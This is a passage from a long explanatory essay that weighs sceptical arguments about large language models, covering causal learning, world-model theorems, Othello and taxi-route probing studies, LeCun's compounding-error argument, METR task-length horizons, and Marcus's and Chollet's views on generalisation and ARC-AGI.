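Even that would leave questions about imagining open. Suppose the chief moves the patrols and the two districts' recorded crime counts swap, which shows that patrols affect the records. The experiment still wouldn't show how many of the 60 crimes recorded in A would have gone unrecorded under light patrols. Light patrols would have recorded 20 of the district's 100 crimes. If all 20 are among the 60, then 40 of the records exist only because of the heavy patrols. If the 20 are among the other 40 crimes, then all 60 records exist only because of them. The experiment gives the same percentages either way.

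### Data that contain experiments

The training data of LLMs differ from the police records because people write about experiments. A sentence such as "when the chief moved the patrols, the recorded crimes moved with them" is just more text for the network to predict, but it reports the result of an intervention. The theorem shows that this result cannot be derived from records of undisturbed districts, so it would settle the matter against LLMs if their training data were all of that kind. It does not rule out learning the result from somebody who has moved the patrols.

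The theorem also does not rule out systems that act, such as a model that runs code and reads the result, or one that learns by reinforcement.

A sceptic can answer that a system that reads about other people's experiments can only repeat their findings. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested whether a system can learn more than that from passive data. This is like asking whether someone could learn to do successful new experiments by reading a textbook of past ones.

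Their simplest environment has five variables, A to E, whose influences on each other change every round. The agent has five moves to set variables and watch the others respond. It is then told to make one variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network only to imitate recordings of an expert program, so the network never acted during training. In the recordings, D never influenced E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the test rounds, D was on the path of the strongest influence on E.

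The network still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the optimal strategy significantly better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whatever had given the highest value so far or following the correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, only five of which mattered in any round, it experimented on the right five even when that combination had never occurred in the recordings. Lampinen and colleagues also found that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word, could extend such strategies to new cases after a few worked examples with explanations.

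None of this contradicts the theorem, because the agents had to intervene during the test. They had learned passively how to find out about causes, and they then learned the causal facts by acting. The environments were tiny, and the designers had already divided them into variables, which is often the hardest part of real science. But the experiments refute the claim that a system trained only on passive data cannot discover causes.

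### What a capable agent must have learned

Some theorems work in the opposite direction, inferring what an agent must have learned from what it can do. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment where some variables influence others. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent what has changed. The agent's regret $\delta$ is how far its average result falls short of the best possible. If the regret is zero for every change in a very large set, then for almost all such problems the agent's decisions alone are enough to work out which of the variables that affect the result influence which others, and how strongly. If the regret is small, the decisions give an approximation whose error grows in proportion to $\delta$.

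The proof works by varying the changes gradually and noting where the agent switches from one decision to another. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. To keep making good decisions without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce their symptoms.

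The theorem's assumptions are demanding, since the agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not alter the environment, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to those that do. Even so, it gives sceptics a valid argument about some systems. If an agent needs a causal model to cope with all these changes, and nobody can get a causal model from observations alone, then an agent that has only observations and no assumptions about causes will fail on some of the changes. Anyone who rejects this conclusion for LLMs has to argue that their data contain more than observations.

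Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents that pursue goals. They assume that the agent can see the whole state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, that each can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities do not change. The agent receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps in order, and for each goal its chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible. Let $P$ be the true probability that some action in some state leads to some other state. An outsider who knows only how the agent acts can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

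$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To estimate the probability of a transition, the method offers the agent repeated choices between two goals that it cannot pursue together. An agent that succeeds often enough has to choose the one it is more likely to achieve, so enough of these choices reveal the probability to within a small error. For a transition with $P = 0.5$ and an agent that does at least 80% as well as possible, the error is at most 0.11 when the goals have up to 51 steps, and less than 0.06 when they have up to 201.

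Richens and colleagues also tried the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was low and fell as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe their whole environment.

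The one important exception is an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. It need not have any such model, and Richens and colleagues prove that its behaviour may reveal nothing about the probabilities. Even if this exception applies to a network trained to predict only the next token, the network could still have a model, since the exception means only that it doesn't need one.

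The theorem's definition of containing a world model is also weak. The agent's behaviour has to determine the probabilities, but the agent doesn't have to use them for planning, so even an enormous look-up table of good actions would qualify. The theorem therefore undermines the idea that a machine could be very capable across many goals without learning anything about how its world works. But it doesn't show that any existing network is that capable, so researchers have to examine existing networks to find out what they have learned.

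### Othello and the streets of Manhattan

*Emergent World Representations* (Kenneth Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a network trained to continue lists of moves in Othello, a board game in which two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and turning over each other's discs. The network received only the names of the squares, with no board and no rules. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that predict some fact from a network's internal activity, and these could recover the state of the board. When the researchers altered the activity so that it encoded a different board, the network's predictions changed to moves that were legal on that board, even when the position could not have come up in training.

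Altering the information matters more than reading it, because a probe may find information that the network never uses. Here, changing the information changed the output. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found a simpler encoding. The network records each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" rather than as black or white, and the researchers could edit its representation of the board by adding and subtracting vectors. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), a linear probe recovers the board with more than 99% accuracy, and similar probes find geographical locations and dates in Llama-2, a general language model.

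"World model" has a narrower meaning in these results than in the theorems. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines it as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that produced the data. Such a representation describes the current state, and a system could have one without being able to predict the result of each action.

Keyon Vafa and colleagues reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). They trained networks on taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a start, a destination and a list of directions. Their most accurate network, which learned from random walks through the streets, chose a legal turn 99% of the time. But they inferred that it had no coherent map, because the street map they reconstructed from its routes bore little resemblance to Manhattan and the network's routes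 got much worse when they forced it to make detours.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of the random-walk network and found a map. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the network's activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They then edited only this activity, so that it encoded an intersection next to the destination. In a sample of 200 cases, the network took the turn that would be right from the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection and 0% without an edit. The network represented the streets less clearly, though still far better than the reconstructed map had suggested. When the researchers inserted an intersection and a turn, the representation of the correct next intersection responded most strongly for about 77% of the streets.

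They also explain why the routes still go wrong. The network packs 4,516 intersections into a small part of its activity, so their representations overlap. Late in a long ride, with the destination still far away, the signal for the taxi's position weakens and the signal for another intersection can mask it. The network then chooses a turn that would be legal there but not where the taxi is. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. With detours, the share of successful rides rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%, so many rides still failed.

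This is a good answer to the claim that the random-walk network had no map, but it does not show that the other networks had one. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same test to a network of the same size trained on near-shortest routes. It represented only 17.1% of the intersections well and hardly ever handled detours. Both networks were trained to predict the next turn, so the difference came from the data. A random walk includes streets that no efficient driver would take, and distinguishing those streets does little to improve the predictions of a network trained only on efficient routes.

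### Planets without gravity

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would be. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to falling apples. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits takes the same step. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

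Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives this as

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The network's forces were poor. The researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, in which the distance plays no part at all. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

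Vafa and colleagues applied the same idea to Othello. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, trained networks on a few examples, and checked whether lists of moves that lead to the same board got the same answer. On this measure, a network of the kind used in LLMs scored 0.703 after learning Othello and 0.708 without having learned it. On a second measure, whether different boards got different answers, the Othello training lowered the score from 0.843 to 0.624. They found that the trained networks tended to lump together boards that allow the same next moves.

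This result is compatible with the earlier Othello results. The edits showed that a network uses its internal board to choose legal moves, while the labels showed that networks trained this way do not use the board when given a different task. That is a weakness by any standard that includes transfer, and it is closer to Doctorow's complaint than to the claim that the networks have no internal board.

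Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with orbits to how the original network's data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so at the start of training the network represented neighbouring points as no more alike than distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear prediction of position from the network's representations had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. Without accurate positions, a network cannot work out distances, and so it cannot work out gravity. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise to the positions during training so that the network learned to recover from its own errors.

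The resulting network performed very well, but it represented orbits more as Kepler did, by the shape of the ellipse, than as Newton did, by the force. When its input covered the last 100 positions, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse with an $R^2$ of about 0.998 and the force with only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues limited the input to the last two positions, the $R^2$ rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. In Newton's mechanics, two positions are enough to predict the next one because they determine where a planet is and how fast it is moving.

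So a general-purpose network can learn to represent force from positions alone. However, Liu and colleagues chose the restriction because they already knew Newton's law, and they could find the force with their probes only because they knew what to look for. They did not test whether the network would apply the law to new tasks, which is where the original network had failed. They also found that the network with the longer view made more accurate predictions, so training that rewarded accuracy alone would have favoured the Keplerian model over the Newtonian one.

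### Evidence from larger models

All of these networks are small and trained on only one subject, so they may be poor guides to large language models. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) concerns more general models. When a prompt uses familiar words to name the positions in an invented space, a model's internal representations of those words shift to match the layout. But in models with openly available weights, the rearranged representations were "largely inert". The models struggled to use them, even to predict the next word. The most advanced reasoning models, which write out their working, did better but were still unreliable.

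*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) followed in September with evidence that a few worked examples in the prompt can get models to use these representations. If so, the earlier failures show only what models do by default. Larger models, too, seem to have the structure but fail to use it.

### What comprehension would have to mean

Doctorow writes that statistical inference does not lead to comprehension, "even if it sometimes approximates it", but he doesn't define comprehension. If it means having an internal model of how part of the world is arranged, and acting on it, his premise is false, because the Othello network and the random-walk taxi network both learned such a model by predicting the next item in a sequence. If it means being able to find out what causes what, Lampinen and colleagues' agents could do so on a small scale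 once they were allowed to act.

In a more demanding sense, having a model of the world means being able to use one general account of a subject to answer whatever question comes up, as a physicist uses Newton's law. The orbit and Othello networks failed to do this, so the premise that learning from correlations cannot yield a model of the world is much better supported in this sense. But failure under one way of training is not enough to establish a premise about all statistical learning. One network learned a map when it was trained on random walks instead of efficient routes, and another learned a representation of force when the format of the coordinates and the length of its context were changed.

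The premise could also be true if comprehension meant a feeling of understanding, or if it required a network's internal states to refer to real streets, which may be impossible for a network that has never sensed one. But the premise would then no longer imply any limit on what the network can do.

A sceptic has a better case for the weaker premise that accurate prediction does not guarantee a general model of what produces the data. The orbit studies support this premise well, at least for small networks. One almost perfect predictor had not learned a usable law of gravity, and the more accurate of two later predictors relied on Kepler's description of orbits rather than on force. These results lend some support to the scaling claim, because they give reason to doubt that enlarging a predictor will be enough. They do not support the method claim, since Liu and colleagues got their representation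 of force from a deep network trained to reduce its error.

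## The argument that small errors add up

Yann LeCun argues that even if a language model nearly always chooses a sensible next word, a long answer contains so many words that a mistake becomes almost certain. A sceptic could therefore expect the model to fail at anything long. The argument applies to any autoregressive system, meaning one that produces its output one step at a time and uses each step as input for the next. It applies even if the system has an excellent model of the world, because the system would still occasionally make mistakes.

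### LeCun's calculation

A Japanese wiki page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), keeps a copy of the thread in which LeCun set this out. He pictures the correct answers to a question as a tree, whose branches are all the ways of continuing that can still end well. If $e$ is the probability that any one token leaves the tree, then the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is

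$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With a 1% chance of error at each step, a system completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time. LeCun accepts that training can lower this error rate, but says one "simply cannot eliminate the problem entirely". He wants language models that are as fluent as today's but not autoregressive. In September 2025 he was still telling a seminar that autoregressive LLMs "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

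LeCun's argument is against one way of producing output, so even if it is sound, it bears mainly on the scaling claim. It does not support the method claim, because the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, which he proposes instead, is also a deep network trained by reducing an error.

It is also easy to read more into the formula than it contains. The number of steps that a system completes half the time is

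$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.69}{e}$$

so halving the error rate doubles the length.

| Error rate per step | Success over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps | Over 10,000 steps | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 steps |
| 0.05% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | 1,386 steps |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 steps |

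A model whose accuracy per step improves from 99% to 99.5% can complete tasks about twice as long with the same chance of success, though the improvement would hardly show up in a test of single steps. For any fixed error rate, the chance of success does approach zero as the task gets longer. But the length a system can manage rises without limit as its error rate falls, so the formula sets no ceiling that applies to all such systems. To establish one, LeCun would need to show that the error rate cannot fall below some value above zero, which the formula does not imply.

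People make errors too. By the same calculation, a bookkeeper who makes one slip in every hundred entries would almost never complete a year's accounts correctly. Bookkeepers manage to because they catch their slips by checking that the columns balance.

### What the formula assumes

The algebra is correct, as Miranda (2026) says in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, but whether real systems meet its conditions is an open question. The argument assumes that errors are independent, so that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely, and that an error is equally likely at every step. It also assumes that every error ruins the result and that the system never repairs one.

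Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts a 2024 interview in which LeCun conceded that independence between errors is a strong assumption. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether a model's training might help it return to the truth after a mistake.

Models that write out their working often do recover in this way. In the discussion of *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant points out that a model can write down a wrong answer and then correct it. The chance of ending up wrong then rises and falls again, whereas on LeCun's account it can only rise. This is a problem for the picture of the tree. If the tree includes answers with corrected mistakes, most mistakes don't take the system out of the tree, and $e$ is much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. If the tree leaves them out, a system can leave the tree and still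 answer the question correctly.

Suppose a system makes an error at 1% of steps but catches and repairs 95% of them. Unrepaired errors then occur at only 0.05% of steps, and a 1,000-step task succeeds about 61% of the time, compared with 0.004% without repairs. Repairs add steps, and the system can make errors in those too, but even if each repair took ten extra steps, the success rate would fall only to about 58%.

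Repetition is another way to catch errors. If a system does each step three times and takes the majority answer, it fails only when at least two attempts are wrong. With an error rate of 1% and independent attempts, that happens at about 0.03% of steps. Adding more attempts reduces the rate exponentially, so the number needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the task's length. This works badly if the system makes the same mistake every time, so LeCun's critics rely on the assumption of independence, as he does.

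Some defenders of the argument doubted that a model could learn to repair its errors. A network trained only on good text gets few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. They thought that to teach it this, people would have to collect an impossibly large number of its mistakes and write a correction for each. Reinforcement learning made much of that work unnecessary, because the model makes its own mistakes during training and is rewarded if it still reaches the right answer.

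### Experiments on long chains of steps

Early experiments seemed to support LeCun. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models without tools on tasks that combine many simple operations, such as multiplying long numbers. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell sharply as the numbers grew. But a current agent can write a short program to do the multiplication, so the number of digits hardly matters.

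Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how well models carry out a plan, separately from how well they make one. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, and on every turn named some of the words and asked for the running total. The models didn't need to know or plan anything. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single turn. The table above shows the same pattern, with a tiny difference in accuracy becoming a large difference in the length of task a model can complete.

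But accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, which the formula does not account for. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues planted errors in the record of earlier turns. Models made more mistakes when the record contained more mistakes, apparently because they continued the pattern of earlier turns. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Larger models also showed this effect, but models trained to reason before answering largely did not.

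So the errors were not independent, and ordinary models did worse than LeCun's formula predicts. This is good evidence for a modest version of the scaling claim, since size alone did not remove the problem. Changing the training and how the model works through a problem removed most of it, and the changed models are still autoregressive.

### How long a task can agents manage?

A running total is a very artificial task. METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face incident, uses software engineering, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and measures their length by how long a human expert needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

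$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the predicted success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the success rate is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

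Most of the following series comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
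| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | roughly 16 hours |

On 3 March 2026, a month before Lee published his figures, METR corrected a mistake in the regularisation (a term that discourages extreme values) used in its curve-fitting. METR estimates in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) that the mistake affected results for recent models by up to 20%, which is small compared with the 180-fold rise from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6.

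METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. To find the task length at which an agent fails half the time, METR needs enough tasks on which it fails, and the best agents fail on few of its tasks. Most tasks used to measure the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January, METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, but only 31 of the 228 took eight hours or more. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", and the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

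The same proportional increase in task length may not always mean the same increase in difficulty, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Even allowing for this uncertainty, the evidence is against a fixed ceiling. The length of tasks that autoregressive systems can complete rose from minutes to many hours in three years. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) attributes the earlier part of that rise mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. In the paper's transcripts, older agents tended to repeat an action that had failed, while newer ones tried something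 else. LeCun's formula leaves out this ability to adapt to mistakes.

In *Against the METR graph*, however, Witkin quotes METR's acknowledgement that very few of its tasks are "punishing". Agents can usually try again after a mistake, which they could not do after sending money to the wrong account. Witkin's conclusion that the benchmark shows almost nothing of substance goes too far, since much real programming also allows second attempts. But the horizons are poor evidence about work in which one error is fatal, which is where LeCun's assumptions are most realistic.

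### Do agents fail at a steady rate?

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed that METR's early results roughly fitted a version of LeCun's formula. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025), he supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Statisticians call this chance the hazard. If it is constant, success declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

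$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

On this model, GPT-4's horizon of 4 minutes means a 16% chance of failing in each minute, and a horizon of 12 hours means about 0.1%.

The model also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, is about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues had found a bigger gap, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. The gap was even bigger for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. The model would therefore predict an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

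Fergus Hamilton fitted a curve in which the hazard, or the chance of failing at a given point in a task, can rise or fall. Hamilton found that it falls as the task goes on, both for agents and, more steeply, for people. Ord changed his mind and accepted this in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. If agents really did become less likely to fail as they went along, that would count against LeCun's argument, which depends on the risk of error continuing at every step.

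But the data don't show that. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, points out that a falling curve can come from a mixture of tasks, each with a constant hazard. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% risk of failure per hour and the other half have a 50% risk. The average risk is 25.5% in the first hour. It falls to 17.4% in the second hour, even though the risk on each task is unchanged, because most of the surviving attempts are at easy tasks.

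Plenty of evidence shows that tasks differ in this way. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is around its 50% horizon. The agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. If each run had an independent, even chance of success, six runs would all succeed on only one task in 64. Much of what looks like random failure at a given length therefore comes from particular tasks that the agent can't do, and retrying those tasks helps little.

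Zhao uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If the hazard within a task is constant, succeeding twice at a task of length $t$ should be as likely as succeeding once at a task of length $2t$. If the hazard rises during the task, two short successes are more likely than one long one. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, Zhao's estimates suggest a rising hazard, as expected if errors compound. The result is less clear in the second release, and it disappears for leading models when Zhao keeps only tasks that METR timed people doing.

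This is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants worked out much of its mathematics. Zhao lists several assumptions that the data cannot verify. One is that a four-hour task behaves like a two-hour task that goes on for longer. If longer tasks are also harder at every stage, the same numbers would appear without any compounding. Still, the paper removes what had looked like good evidence against LeCun. Horizon data show that agents can manage much longer tasks than before, but not that errors no longer accumulate during those tasks.

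### The reliability gap

An agent that succeeds half the time can be useful to someone who can quickly check its work, but not to someone who has to rely on the result without checking it. Under Ord's original model, an agent's 99% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, is one sixty-ninth of its 50% horizon, or about ten minutes if the 50% horizon is 12 hours. The true figure could be lower, because measured 80% horizons are shorter than the model predicts. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

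Reliability has improved along with task length. Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task agents can complete 80% of the time doubled every 204 days, nearly the same rate as the length they can complete half the time, which doubled every 207 days. If that continues, agents will become reliable at tasks of any given length some time after they can first complete them half the time.

Agents do less well on ordinary work than on the benchmark. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the risk of failure per hour were constant, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so 46% on the shorter tasks would imply about 21% on the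 longer ones. The actual figure of 35% suggests that success depends heavily on the particular task, as it did with METR's tasks. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses such data to estimate the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. His estimates are about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Forecasts that extrapolate METR's benchmark give figures 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible requests. But a large gap remains, and he thinks it is growing.

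The benchmark may overstate agents' abilities because its tasks have clear success criteria. An agent that can run a test finds out immediately that its code is wrong and can fix it. Much other work provides no such feedback. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents appear to have finished can still need substantial correction.

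METR originally found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and later that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the results as a whole instead of scoring them automatically. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that need judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

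A sceptic could use these results to make a stronger argument than LeCun's. In the example above, the error rate went from hopeless to tolerable because the system caught and repaired 95% of its mistakes. If models catch that many only when a test or a fixed answer reveals them, errors will keep accumulating in work where nobody can write the test in advance. Producing one token at a time would then have little to do with the problem, and a system built to LeCun's design would face it too.

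## The argument that these systems do not generalise or keep learning

Work that nobody can write a test for in advance is often work that nobody has done before, so a system has to adapt to it instead of repeating what it practised. Several well-known AI researchers doubt that today's deep learning can do this. Some argue that networks generalise badly, meaning that they cope with cases that resemble their training data and fail on others. Others object that a model stops learning once its training ends.

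### Marcus's appraisal

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wrote the best-known list of objections in *Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018). Most of its ten items are versions of three objections: networks need too much data, transfer poorly to new situations, and have no built-in structure for representing abstract relations.

To illustrate deep learning's need for data, Marcus defines a "schmister" as a sister over the age of 10 but under 21. You can tell from that one sentence, without any examples, whether you have any schmisters. Deep learning in 2018 had no way to learn from a definition, and image classifiers typically needed about a million labelled pictures to learn a thousand categories.

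His evidence on transfer includes results from the video game Breakout. Admirers of one system that learned the game said it had discovered how to tunnel through the wall of bricks, but a similar, more efficient system failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly. In another experiment, adding one misleading sentence to a passage cut the average accuracy of sixteen question-answering networks from 75% to 36%.

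Critics argue that language is built from phrases inside phrases, while networks learn correlations between features in a flat list. A system that can't distinguish "John promised Mary to leave" from "John promised to leave Mary" can't work out whether John is leaving Mary.

Marcus thinks most of these problems have the same source, which he demonstrated with a small experiment in 1997. He trained networks to output the same binary number they received, using only even numbers as examples. They handled new even numbers well but failed on all the odd ones, turning 15 into 14. The last binary digit of an even number is always 0, so the networks had learned to always output 0 for that digit.

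The result is less damning than it looks, because "copy the number" and "copy every digit but the last, and make that one 0" fit the training data equally well, just as two explanations fitted the police records in the earlier example. People prefer the first rule because they expect digits to behave alike. But this supports Marcus's recommendation to give networks some of the expectations that people have. He wants to keep deep learning as "one tool among many" and combine it with other techniques, such as programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules.

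Much of the list is out of date. A current chatbot can use the word "schmister" correctly as soon as someone defines it. Marcus also wrote that no training set would tell a machine how to free a rope caught in the spokes of a bicycle, but chatbots now give sensible advice about that too. He qualified nearly every heading with "thus far", so he was describing the limits of deep learning in 2018 without claiming they were permanent.

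Marcus's conclusion has changed less than the systems have. In a September 2025 essay for The New York Times, he still argued that enlarging LLMs would not produce AGI, and he recommended explicit world models and some built-in knowledge of things like space and causality. Two months earlier, he had claimed that reasoning models vindicate his hybrid approach when they write and run code, because the code is symbolic. He has a point about the value of symbols, but the network wrote the code itself, without anyone building it into the model by hand. If such a network counts as a hybrid, Marcus's position is compatible with deep learning leading to general intelligence.

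A small experiment by Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, gives him more direct support. Their program contains no neural network and searches for short programs that explain a puzzle's examples. It solved 13% of a public set of abstract puzzles for about $0.000035 each. When they combined it with the network that had won the previous year's competition on such puzzles, the combined system scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard. They conclude that the combination is better than either part alone. Large models have since scored far higher on the same kind of puzzle, but at much greater cost.

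### Intelligence as efficient learning

François Chollet designed those puzzles around the definition of intelligence he gave in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019). There he defends critics who are accused of moving the goalposts because, whenever a machine masters something that used to require intelligence, they say it wasn't intelligence after all. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability they could have used to learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability. Its developers can give it any level of skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data, and the skill then reflects their intelligence more than the program's.

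This is why Chollet defines intelligence by efficiency in learning. His full definition uses algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Leaving out the weights for different tasks and ways of learning them, it says roughly that

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

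Priors are what the system knows about the task before it starts, experience is what it receives while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what it has already seen. If two systems reach the same standard at a new game, one after twenty rounds and the other after twenty million, the first is much more intelligent by this definition.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but not that it is the whole of it. A doctor who learned slowly forty years ago may still diagnose patients better than a student who learns quickly. By OpenAI's standard of economically valuable work, a machine with enough skill could count as AGI even if it learned inefficiently.

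### What an ARC task asks

Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, to measure this kind of learning. A task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns each input into its output, then apply it to a new input. Real tasks use two-dimensional grids, but this invented task with single rows works the same way, with numbers for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

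| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 0 0 0 2 | 2 5 5 5 2 |
| Second example | 0 3 0 3 0 | 0 3 5 3 0 |
| Test | 4 0 0 4 0 | ? |

The answer is 4 5 5 4 0, because the rule fills the gap between two matching cells with colour 5. Every task has a different rule, so memorising old answers should not help. The tasks rely only on knowledge that Chollet believes humans have from birth or soon after, such as the idea of an object, to make comparisons with people fair.

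Version 2, from March 2025, has the same format but harder rules. Version 3, from March 2026, replaces the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do and even what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level:

$$\text{score} = \min\left(1,\ \left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{AI actions}}\right)^2\right)$$

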